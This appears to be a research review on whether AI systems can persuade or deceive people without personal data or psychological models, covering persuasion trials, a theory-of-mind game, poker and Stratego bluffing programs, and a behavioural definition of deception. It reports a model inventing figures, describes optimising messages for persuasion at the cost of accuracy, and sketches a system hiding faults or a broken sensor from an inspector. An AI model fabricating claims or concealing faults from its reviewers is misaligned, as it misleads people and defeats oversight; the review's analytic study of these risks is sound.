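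It is also possible to know roughly what a change would do to a group without being able to predict its members. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both their participants and the simulations. Simulations based on a short self-description predicted individual opinions no better than the most common answer did (59.7%). Yet across the experiments, their effect sizes correlated with the human ones about as strongly as those of simulations based on full interviews, with both correlations above 0.9. They exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of almost six. Five experiments are very few, and the language model's training data may have included reports of them. The short self-descriptions can't have provided information about how people respond to these experiments.

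## Persuasion experiments that vary what is known about the recipient

A persuader has to find a message that works as well as forecast how people will respond to it. If manipulation needs knowledge of individuals, a language model given facts about its recipient should persuade much better than one without them. Researchers can test this by giving a model facts about some recipients, chosen at random, so that it can personalize its messages to them, and withholding such facts for the others. The comparison is only informative if the same model argues for the same position in both cases. Comparing a personalized model with a human writer, for example, would mix the effect of the facts with the effect of the model's skill at arguing.

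### Nearly 77,000 participants

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports by far the largest test. Across three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models argued for stances on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a stance from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is the difference in average final rating between people who had these conversations and a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

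Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of personalization:

- They put the participant's first rating, and the reasons the participant had written for it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on conversations that came with participants' ratings, reasons and nine demographic and political facts, such as age, gender and party.
- They had a second model, which also had all this information, score possible replies and pick the one it predicted would persuade best.

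Without personalization, the models had a persuasive effect of 8.5 percentage points. Personalization added an average of 0.43 points across the three methods (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. Facts about the recipient therefore made the models about 5% more persuasive, and the sample was large enough to rule out a much bigger average gain from these methods.

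Personalization can help only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose half of a population shifts by 9 points after message A and by 8 after message B, and the other half does the reverse. Sending everyone the same message produces an average shift of 8.5 points, and matching every person perfectly produces 9. If the shifts were 15 and 2, matching would raise the average from 8.5 to 15. Hackenburg and colleagues take their small gain as support for theories in which people's responses differ only a little. The small gain could also mean that current models are bad at predicting which message suits whom. If people respond alike, a persuader needs to know little more than the average effect of each message, which is an aggregate statistic.

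Participants typed replies that often revealed what they thought, so the models without personal data could still get information about them. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of having the facts in advance. A fixed 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model. The conversation's additional 3.6 points may have come from the model using what people told it, or simply from people reading more arguments.

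### What helped more than personal data

Other changes to the models had much larger effects. Several involved post-training, which is any training after a model's main training on text.

| Change to the persuader | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Facts about the recipient | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the main training | 1.59 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
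| A reward model that picks replies (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o by its developer | 3.50 |

The reward model is the most relevant of these to population data. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With the reward model, a small open model persuaded at least as well as an older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on average. The reward model took the current conversation as input, but it was trained on other people's responses. In the terms used earlier, it encoded interventional knowledge about a population, and for the open models, using it increased persuasion about five times as much as using facts about the recipient.

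The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best among eight strategies, raising the effect from 8.34 to 10.60 points. Two strategies from the psychology of persuasion, moral reframing (presenting a position in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (relying on listening and sharing experiences), did worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and information density explained 44% of the variation in effects between all the conditions they tested. They randomized the strategies, not the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations could have contributed. Still, the same pattern appeared when they changed the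 instructions or the training.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The newer post-training of GPT-4o, which produced the largest gain in the table, also lowered the share of accurate claims by 12.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model with every feature set for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make 22.5 claims per conversation. Of those claims, 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate, compared with about one per conversation under average conditions.

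The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This test is weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive than accurate ones across all conditions, after controlling for the total number of claims.

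### Debates with demographic labels

A smaller experiment became well known for appearing to show the opposite. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 900 people for 600 ten-minute debates on topics such as school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half the debates of each kind, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

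The most widely reported result was that GPT-4 with these labels had 81.2% higher odds of raising agreement than a human opponent without them. Odds are easy to misread as percentages of people. If 30% of those who debated a human ended above some level of agreement, 81.2% higher odds would raise that share to about 44%. GPT-4 without the labels had 21.9% higher odds than a human, a difference that was not statistically significant and would raise the share to about 34%. The labels did not detectably help human debaters.

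Isolating the value of the labels requires comparing GPT-4 with the labels to GPT-4 without them. Dividing the two odds (1.812/1.219) gives 1.49, or about 49% higher odds with the labels. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this difference as significant (P = 0.04). *Author Correction* (September 2026) reported a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the 95% interval runs from 2.9% lower odds to 127.6% higher. Salvi and colleagues now advise caution in crediting the advantage entirely to personalization.

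The experiment had 150 debates in each of its four groups, too few to distinguish useless labels from labels that double the odds. It therefore doesn't contradict the much more precise result from Britain. The debates also show little about how the labels might have helped. GPT-4's writing had much the same measured features with and without them, and relied heavily on logic and factual knowledge in both cases.

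### Messages for the right person and the wrong one

Demographic labels may be too crude, and a person's psychology might be more useful. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) tested this in seven studies with 1,788 participants in total. The researchers asked GPT-3 and ChatGPT for messages to suit particular traits, using prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the second study, with 471 people, more extraverted, conscientious or open participants tended to prefer the ads written for people like them. Agreeableness made no difference. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to personality didn't noticeably weaken the preference.

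In these early studies, participants chose between an ad for extraverts and an ad for introverts. Their choices show that a matching ad is more appealing than one written for the opposite kind of person, but it might not be more appealing than a good ad written for everyone. The model needed only one word or phrase about the recipient to write a matching ad, and it supplied the rest from general information about what extraverts like.

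Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, included the missing comparison. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each participant read six short appeals from cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or human writers had produced generic appeals and appeals for particular combinations of age, gender, politics and religiosity. Every participant saw generic appeals, appeals that fitted their own profile, and appeals for a deliberately wrong profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might read an appeal for young, secular, left-leaning women.

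In the first experiment, personalized appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, correctly personalized appeals received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for wrongly personalized ones. The gain was statistically significant but came to about a quarter of a cent per appeal. In the second experiment's ratings of persuasiveness, on a seven-point scale, GPT-4.5's generic and correctly personalized appeals scored almost the same (4.94 and 4.93), but its wrongly personalized ones scored 4.55. Human writers' appeals got similar ratings whichever profile the writers had used.

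A system with only population data would face this risk of mismatch, because it would have to guess each recipient's profile from group rates. If the goal were higher ratings, it should never guess, since a correct profile didn't raise them and a wrong one lowered them. But the donations in the second experiment suggest that guessing would reduce donations very little and sometimes increase them. Real guesses would also be less inaccurate than the wrong profiles tested here, which reversed every trait that could be reversed, because group rates would usually get some traits right.

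### Advice on stocks, floods and relationships

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for personalization. The researchers asked 240 people to rank three drug companies as investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4 and rank them again. The model argued for one of the six possible rankings, assigned in rotation. For half the participants, it also had a profile that included their age, occupation, income, household, location and values, and it tied every reply to some fact about their lives. The evidence about the companies and the order of the arguments were the same with or without the profile.

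Of the participants who received these tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. Their odds of moving further toward the model's ranking were roughly double those of the others (95% interval 1.23 to 3.38 times). Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the model as more correct, trustworthy or intelligent. Matching the model's style to a participant's personality had no reliable effect on the rankings.

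Yet in another experiment, the same model became less persuasive when it used personal details. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that had to set a budget for the risks of a flood barrier. Experts recommended the budget, and GPT-5.4 argued against them to 407 participants. In some conversations it explained its points with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The plain, neutral version reduced confidence in the experts most. Analogies or a warm tone alone made the model less persuasive, and using both together only made up the loss. In every version, most participants who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

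The personal facts are relevant to the decision in only one of the two experiments. Someone's income and age are reasons to prefer a safer or riskier stock, so mentioning them can strengthen the argument. A hobby is irrelevant to whether a city should fund a flood barrier, and an analogy to gardening may only distract.

Personal data doesn't necessarily become more valuable with longer contact. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third had only that day's conversation. Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot and thought it more competent, at about the same rate with all three versions. After the first day's session, participants said they were less inclined to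 take advice from either personalized version than from the third. The version with memory had no earlier conversations to use yet, so the instructions to personalize probably put people off more than the data did.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), by Wei, Qu and colleagues, used much more intimate data. Twenty-four people in virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo. In half of the conversations, the model received their heart rate and pupil size, either secretly or openly. Their opinions moved toward the model's position in 53% of the conversations with these signals and 26% of those without. But the model was told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone only in the conversations with signals, where it also asked fewer questions. Nobody tested the model with another person's signals, so the gain may have come from the change in style rather than from accurate knowledge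 of the participant.

### Why the trials disagree

The table lists what each tailored message drew on and what it gained over the comparison.

| Trial | Facts about the recipient | Could population data supply them? | Result of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes demographics | Only guesses at demographics | 0.43 points more persuasion |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic labels | As guesses | 49% higher odds, not significant |
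| Matz and colleagues, early studies | One trait or value | As a poor guess | Usually preferred to the opposite message |
| Caffier and colleagues | Four demographic labels | As guesses | No gain in donations, then a small one |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics and values | Only guesses at demographics | 59.2% changed rankings, against 35.0% |
| Yazan and colleagues | Job, studies or hobbies | As poor guesses | Less persuasion, unless also warm |
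| Akbulut and colleagues | Questionnaire or past conversations | No | Mostly none |
| Wei and colleagues | Live heart rate and pupil size | No | 53% moved, against 26% |

A demographic label puts a person in a group, and anything a persuader infers from it comes from knowledge of that group. Population data can supply that knowledge, and often a good guess at the label too. If a staffing table shows that most of a plant's engineers are men over 50, a system can guess that its reviewer is one of them. But no table could show that this reviewer distrusts airflow simulations because one once gave a badly wrong answer. The reviewer would have to say so, or someone would have to write it down.

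The evidence that labels alone make messages more persuasive is weak. Salvi and colleagues' result is uncertain, Caffier and colleagues found a tiny gain, and Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which political messages based on demographic and political profiles did no better than untargeted ones. The gain in their own experiment came from using labels and values together, so it is unclear how much the labels contributed.

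The value of stated beliefs is harder to judge, because no trial fully withheld them while keeping everything else the same. Rahman and colleagues gave the model every participant's first ranking and reasons, even in the untailored version. In the British experiments, people could state their beliefs during the conversation. Both comparisons may therefore understate how much less persuasive a model would be without any access to beliefs.

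The choice of baseline can also make personalization appear to help. Caffier and colleagues mention a study in which personalized conversations raised more for charity than conversations about an unrelated topic, but that comparison gives little evidence about the effect of personalization. Yazan and colleagues describe a series of political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalization looked like the most effective strategy after three rounds. In the fourth round, Lin and colleagues added a group whose answers weren't personalized and found no significant difference between personalized and non-personalized answers.

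The outcomes measured vary just as much. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and the outcomes it lists include changed attitudes, compliance and how effective a message seemed. People can like a message or act on it without doing both, as the donations and the stock rankings show.

Most of these trials also involved only one conversation or a few short messages. Even five days is short compared with a year of working with the same operators. All the trials report averages over many recipients, so a gain of 0.43 points could include large gains for a few people.

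### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion isn't always manipulation, since accurate, relevant facts can change someone's mind through their own judgment. In the British experiments, 81% of the claims were accurate. Caffier and colleagues cite a study of 2,190 people who believed in conspiracy theories. Conversations with a language model reduced their belief by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. A rating scale can measure a shift toward the model's position, but not whether good evidence or a trick produced it.

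Some of the trials come closer to manipulation. GPT-5.4 presented a stock ranking as its own judgment when the researchers had assigned it, and GPT-4 Turbo used signals that participants didn't know it had. The inaccurate claims in the British experiments could mislead people, but deception requires intent, which a count of errors can't establish. A system may also influence people without aiming to. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) cites work by Potter and colleagues showing that biased language models can shift users' opinions even when nobody designed them to persuade.

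Knowledge of individuals might be more useful to a manipulator than to an honest persuader. A fact about someone's debts or recent bereavement adds little to an argument about school uniforms, but it could help a great deal in frightening or pressuring that person. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test such tactics. The small average gains from personalization therefore can't show that private information would be of as little use to a system that set out to exploit it.

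### What the models knew before they met anyone

Every AI persuader in these experiments was trained on a vast amount of human text. Hackenburg and colleagues list between 2.4 and 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for the models where the figure is public. Such text includes arguments, advertisements, apologies and advice, along with people's reactions to them. When researchers withheld a participant's profile, they removed a few facts about that person but not what the model had learned about people in general.

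A small effect of personalization therefore shows that a model already trained on a great deal of data about people in general becomes only slightly more persuasive, on average, when given a few more facts about one of them. It does not show that a system without such training could persuade anyone. Similarly, testing whether experienced salespeople need a customer's file wouldn't tell us how well someone who had never met a human being would sell. Matz and colleagues expected ChatGPT to be good at personalization partly because it had learned from a wide range of human language.

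In a restriction proposal, withholding records of individuals is therefore a poor substitute for withholding general knowledge of people. A model with that general knowledge can shift opinions by several points without any records, and can improve further by learning which replies persuaded other people.

The importance of information density raises a different problem, because a system that knows ventilation thoroughly could fill a report with technical claims without any data on its reader. Some of those claims might be wrong. An engineer could check many of them, whereas most participants in a nine-minute political conversation could not check the claims they were given. A system that had never read human arguments might also fail to choose the facts that people treat as reasons, but none of these experiments tested one.

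## Persuasion and deception without reasoning about beliefs

The AI persuaders in those experiments had learned a great deal about people from text, but their success doesn't show that they worked out what any listener believed or wanted. They may only have repeated arguments that tend to work. Developers of a domain-restricted AI could plausibly keep psychology out of its training data, but any data involving people will contain regularities in their behavior. If those regularities are enough for manipulation, a system with no psychological model could still be dangerous.

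### A game about choosing what to reveal

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game called MindGames to try to separate the two kinds of persuasion. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, each of which raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three attributes, making nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to pick one of the proposals. The target doesn't know four of the facts. Learning two of those four would lead the target to choose the persuader's proposal, but learning all four would lead to a different choice, so the persuader can't win by revealing everything.

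In the worked example, the proposals concern AI policy, and the target likes safety, fast development and public trust. The persuader wants proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The persuader should reveal that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, and should not mention B, which would speed up development and raise trust. The table scores each liked effect as +1 and each disliked effect as −1, and the starting scores are invented.

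| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| After the two useful facts | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| After all four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Luck rarely wins this game. Two of the nine facts help, two spoil the result and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, perhaps repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

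The first factor is the chance of never revealing a spoiler, and the bracketed factor is the chance that both helpful facts come up among the rest. The product peaks at 7.5% when n = 6.

Moore and colleagues ran two versions of the game. In the revealed version, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the hidden version, the persuader had to find this out by asking. They reasoned that success in the hidden version requires planning theory of mind, their term for using a causal theory of mind in conversation to plan how to change someone's beliefs and thereby their behavior.

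The first target was a bot that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and always chose the best proposal given its values and what it knew, so flattery and rhetoric had no effect on it. The next targets were people who role-played someone with assigned values, and the last were people who used their own values, which a survey had recorded beforehand. The persuaders were human volunteers and OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

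| Target | What the target knew and valued | o3's success | Human persuaders' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% of about 200 games | 29% of 202 |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% of about 200 | 22% of 199 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% of 43 | 34% of 44 |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% of 35 | 35% of 62 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% of 23 | 37% of 57 |
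| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% of 18 | 54% of 48 |

When the values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance against the bot, but it persuaded about half of the people who played the bot's part.

The results with human targets are much less precise than those with the bot. Moore and colleagues planned 200 games per condition, but cut that to 100 when too many participants dropped out. They then excluded any game in which the target's first choice didn't match the values the target was supposed to have, which removed most of the remaining games. Of the 83 games in which o3 could see people's own values, 18 remained. If the games are treated as independent, o3's 94% success rate in those 18 is consistent with a true rate of about 74% to 99%, and its 43% in the hidden version with a true rate of about 26% to 63%. When Moore and colleagues put the excluded games back, o3's benefit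 from seeing people's values was no longer statistically significant, but its lead over human persuaders in the revealed version remained.

### How o3 persuaded people without asking

When o3 tried to persuade people whose assigned values were hidden from it, it asked what they knew or wanted only 0.4 times per game and revealed 4.4 facts. It asked more often, 2.2 times per game, when it could already see the answers. A persuader trying to work out what each target knew and wanted would presumably ask more often when the answers were hidden.

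Part of the explanation is that human targets were more helpful than the bot. They volunteered what they cared about, which gave persuaders some of the information they would otherwise have had to ask for. They also seem to have handled ties differently. When two proposals looked equally good, the bot kept its earlier preference, whereas a person might go along with the persuader if they had nothing to lose.

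These differences don't explain everything. Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after reading the same conversations. In the hidden version with assigned values, o3's messages would have persuaded the bot in 2% of games, although they persuaded 51% of the people. In one conversation, o3 seemed to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls can hide problems. The bot's values were fixed, so that kind of argument couldn't have persuaded it.

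Persuasion usually didn't hurt the targets. In the games with assigned values, they made the same choice the bot would have made 61% of the time, an equally good one 20% of the time, and a better one, judged by all nine facts, 19% of the time. Some games had an option that suited both sides, so much of this persuasion was closer to cooperation than manipulation.

Some of o3's statements look much more like deception. In a published conversation about ocean energy, o3 told its target that one proposal would improve the ecosystem by about 20% and pay the local municipality 2% of the revenue from power sales. Neither figure came from the game, which specified only whether a proposal would raise or lower each attribute. Inventing plausible figures takes knowledge of ocean energy and of what reports usually contain, but no knowledge of the listener's beliefs, so a ventilation system could invent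 airflow figures in the same way.

### Lack of understanding or failure to ask

Moore and colleagues infer from three results that o3 has an associative theory of mind and that people also have a causal one. First, o3's success rate against the bot fell from 65% when the target's values were revealed to 6% when they were hidden and o3 had to discover them, while people did about as well either way. Second, in hidden games people asked the bot an average of 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, as if it were sharing information indiscriminately. Third, o3's behavior changed less between the two versions than people's did. The researchers argue that in the revealed version, o3 could match the target's listed preferences to the listed facts without tracking what it still needed to learn.

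They also list other explanations, including weak multi-step planning, limited working memory and a bot that was unnaturally uncooperative. The bot relied on GPT-4o to recognize questions and disclosures. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that a human rater thought contained a disclosure.

An earlier version of the study offers some evidence about which explanation is right. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in o1-preview, a predecessor of o3, which won 78% of games with the bot's values revealed and roughly 20% with them hidden. They then changed the hidden version. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences didn't help, but showing the model one well-played game raised its success to 60%. When they made it choose between asking and telling on every turn, it won 80%,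 about as many as with the values revealed. Each variant had only 20 games, but the effects are large.

That evidence suggests o1-preview could use the answers well but mostly failed to seek them. Moore and colleagues reply that knowing what to ask is essential to theory of mind, because someone with a good model of other people would realize that their values might differ. That is reasonable, but one sample game largely fixed the failure, so o1-preview seems to have lacked the habit of asking more than the ability.

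Calling o3's ability associative raises a further difficulty. Even in the revealed version, the persuader has to work out what the target would choose after learning one fact and not another. This means predicting the effect of changing a belief, the kind of prediction that distinguishes causal from associative theory of mind. But the game is so simple that the persuader can get the answer by adding up a few scores. A model could pass the revealed version, or persuade a human being, with either kind of theory of mind.

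Like the other AI persuaders, o3 had learned from human text, so it can't stand in for a system that has only behavioral regularities. The experiment shows, more narrowly, that a persuader can succeed with people while doing very little to find out what they think.

### Planting false beliefs by moving objects

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and newer models do better on a related test. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to produce particular beliefs in simulated characters without talking to them. The test adapts a classic puzzle in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box. Psychologists usually ask where Sally will look, but here the model had to arrange the scene, for example by sending a character out of the room before moving an object. Some goals involved beliefs about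 other characters' beliefs, such as making one character wrong about what another believes. The test had 600 tasks, with 120 goals in each of five settings.

GPT-5 completed about 80% of all tasks. Of the 440 that required a false belief, it completed 350, compared with 209 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and at most one for two older models. It was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants, although its results varied more across settings than theirs.

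Slater and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have used shortcuts. The characters always go where the model sends them and believe whatever they last saw, so a model could succeed by keeping a list of who was in which room and when. The researchers also gave each model a story that produced the same beliefs and asked questions about it. GPT-5 got at least one of those questions wrong in 74 of the 350 false-belief tasks it completed, so its ability to produce a situation was partly separate from its ability to describe it.

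The task is closer to the revealed version of MindGames than to the hidden one because the characters have no private values to discover, so it doesn't show whether newer models have learned to ask about such values. Even GPT-5 is more than a year old, so o3's 6% is poor evidence about what current models would do. The test does show that causing a false belief can require little knowledge of psychology. A system that had only the rule "people act on what they last saw" could hide a broken sensor from an inspector by moving it after the inspector had left the room.

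### Learning to bluff without people

All of those models had learned from human writing, but programs can also learn games without human data by playing against copies of themselves. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained Pluribus this way to play six-player Texas hold'em, in which players hold hidden cards and can win either by having the best hand or by betting until everyone else gives up.

Pluribus began by playing at random. After each practice hand, the training program reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It could do this because the opponents were copies of Pluribus, so it had access to their strategies. It added the differences to a running total for each action, called the counterfactual regret, and made actions with higher totals more likely in later hands.

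Bluffing comes from this arithmetic. Suppose a copy with a worthless hand doesn't bet when there are 100 chips in the pot. If the opponent would have folded to a bet of 100, betting would have won the pot, so the regret for betting rises by 100. The copies then bet more of their worthless hands. Opponents who call those bets win more, which raises their regret for calling, so they call more often and bluffs become less profitable.

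In a simplified final round, the point where this settles is easy to calculate. If a fraction q of the bets are bluffs, an opponent who calls wins 200 chips (the pot and the bet) with probability q and loses 100 otherwise. Calling breaks even when

200q = 100(1 − q),

so q is one third. A player who bluffs more often than that loses money to opponents who call, and a player who bluffs less often gives opponents a reason to fold every time. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown describes the aim as being unpredictable, because opponents would simply fold if the program bet only with good hands.

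Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker over 12 days against professionals who had each won more than $1 million, facing five at a time. According to Facebook (2019), whose researchers developed it with Carnegie Mellon University, it won about five big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet), a margin professionals consider decisive. The computing for its training cost less than $150. Pluribus never adjusted to its opponents' habits, and it bluffed them without using personal data, population data or any other information about people.

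Pluribus did have something that resembles a model of an opponent's beliefs. Before acting, it calculated how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each hand it might hold, then chose a strategy that was balanced across all those hands. An opponent who knew the strategy and watched the betting would arrive at the same probabilities. Pluribus was in effect tracking what its actions had revealed, though it derived this entirely from its own strategy and the rules.

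The same approach works in Stratego, a board game in which each side has 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the other. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained purely by self-play. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players online. In one game it used a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase an opponent's 8, as if the Scout were the powerful 10. The opponent brought up a Spy, the only piece that can defeat a 10 by attacking it, and lost the Spy to the Scout. In another game DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that made it look weak, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8.

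DeepNash had no component that estimated the opponent's hidden pieces. Perolat and colleagues use words such as "deception" for convenience, because a human observer would naturally describe the play that way. But at every turn they gave the program a list of the ranks that each of its own pieces could still have, based only on what both players had seen. The program therefore received information about what its opponent could know, although it had no concept of knowing.

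A newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, has surpassed the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report that it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. Niemeijer could study its play for three weeks, but the program couldn't adapt to its opponent. Ataraxos has a network, trained on its own games, that predicts which pieces the opponent has. Its developers call this a belief network, which is misleading here because it doesn't predict what the opponent believes.

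These programs disprove the general claim that misleading people requires a model of human psychology. They don't show that a system without such a model could mislead people about any subject, because the rules of a game provide much of the information that the model would otherwise have to. The rules list every move an opponent can make and set the opponent's goal, which is to win. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a player with the best possible strategy can't lose on average against any opponent, so it has little need to know what the opponent is like. Brown and Sandholm point out that this guarantee doesn't hold in most other situations.

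Self-play also requires a simulator that can run huge numbers of games. Sokota and colleagues expect their methods to work for problems where developers can build a fast and accurate one. Nobody has a set of rules that describes how an engineer will review a ventilation design, and a good simulator of that engineer would itself be a human model. But developers could instead train a system in a game with hidden information, such as one between a designer who may conceal faults and an inspector who can make only a few checks. The system could learn when to conceal a fault without encountering any facts about people, and part of that skill might carry over to a human inspector, who also has limited time.

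### Whether a bluff is deception

Deception has to be intentional, and it isn't obvious that a program like DeepNash intends anything. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that depends only on what a system does and would do. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. A system S deceives T about a proposition if

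- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T has a false belief about the proposition, and
- S does not believe the proposition.

The definition treats belief and intention as patterns of behavior. T believes something if T acts as though T had seen that it was true, and would have acted differently on seeing that it was false. S intends an outcome if the outcome was the reason for S's choice, which is the case if S would have been content with another action had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

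Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a small war game. An army is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only its commander knows which. The commander either defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and decides whether to attack. The enemy wants to attack only a weak army. The commander gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 more for defending if the army is strong or retreating if it is weak.

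The commander's best strategy is always to defend. The enemy sees the army defending, knows that it is probably strong, and doesn't attack. A weak army that defends scores 2, while one that retreats is attacked and scores 1. All three conditions hold when the army is weak. The enemy acts as though the army were strong, and would have attacked on seeing that it was weak. If the enemy were certain not to attack, a weak army would retreat and score 3, so the commander must be defending to prevent the attack. And the commander doesn't believe that the army is strong, since the commander would defend whether it was strong or weak.

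The definition requires S to aim at T's decision but does not require S to aim at T's belief. A system that aims only to influence what people do, and has no representation of what they think, can therefore satisfy it.

DeepNash's play with the Scout appears to qualify as deception. The opponent acted as though the piece were a 10, and would surely have captured it with the 8 had they known it was a Scout. DeepNash had full information about its own piece. Intention is harder to establish, because that requires testing whether the program would still have chased the 8 if the opponent had been bound to lose the Spy anyway. The definition also applies only to systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects. DeepNash's network was fixed before it played humans, and only more training would have changed it. If the training counts as part of the system, DeepNash meets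 this condition.

The condition about false belief faces a more serious objection. A good poker player may fold to a bet knowing that one such bet in three is a bluff. The player acts as though the bettor's hand were strong, but it would be odd to call that accurate estimate a false belief. The enemy in the war game likewise correctly judges the army to be 90% likely to be strong. The definition still counts them as deceived whenever the bettor is bluffing or the army is weak. It also ignores consent, so it doesn't distinguish poker players, who agree to be bluffed, from the reviewers of a ventilation design, who don't.

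People who think that deceivers must represent the beliefs they cause can reject the behavioral definition and say that these programs only produce misleading moves, but the player lost the Spy either way. Someone overseeing an AI can use experiments to test whether it meets the behavioral definition, whereas a search for a stored model of the victim's mind would find nothing in DeepNash and might give false reassurance.

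Sahbane and colleagues also tried to prevent deception without removing knowledge. They trained the commander to ignore the effect of its actions on the enemy's decision, and it learned the honest strategy of retreating when weak. In another game, where one player could benefit only by informing the other, the same method left the first player with nothing to learn. Checking each new strategy for deception and rejecting the deceptive ones worked in both games. But the games are tiny, and the check has to cover every possible situation.

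### Behavior rules in animals

Biologists have argued about the same distinction for decades. In a 1984 chapter on animal signals, John Krebs and Richard Dawkins used "mind-reading" to mean statistical prediction. A dog usually bares its teeth before it bites, and another dog that has learned or evolved to respond to bared teeth can get away in time without any idea of anger.

Once some animals predict in this way, others can exploit them. A dog that bares its teeth can frighten a rival away from a bone even when it wouldn't have bitten. Krebs and Dawkins called this manipulation. Suppose a bite harms the rival five times as much as the bone benefits it, and a rival who stays gets the bone whether or not it is bitten. The rival is then better off retreating as long as more than one threat in five is real, so up to four in five can be bluffs. As in poker, a balance between signals and responses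 can sustain bluffing without any reasoning about beliefs. Here natural selection, rather than self-play, produces the balance, and the knowledge that the bluffer exploits is an aggregate statistic about how dogs behave.

Chimpanzees are a harder case because their behavior is flexible enough to suggest some understanding of other minds. In experiments that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room with two pieces of food. A barrier hid one piece from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee tended to go for the hidden piece, as though it understood what its rival could see.

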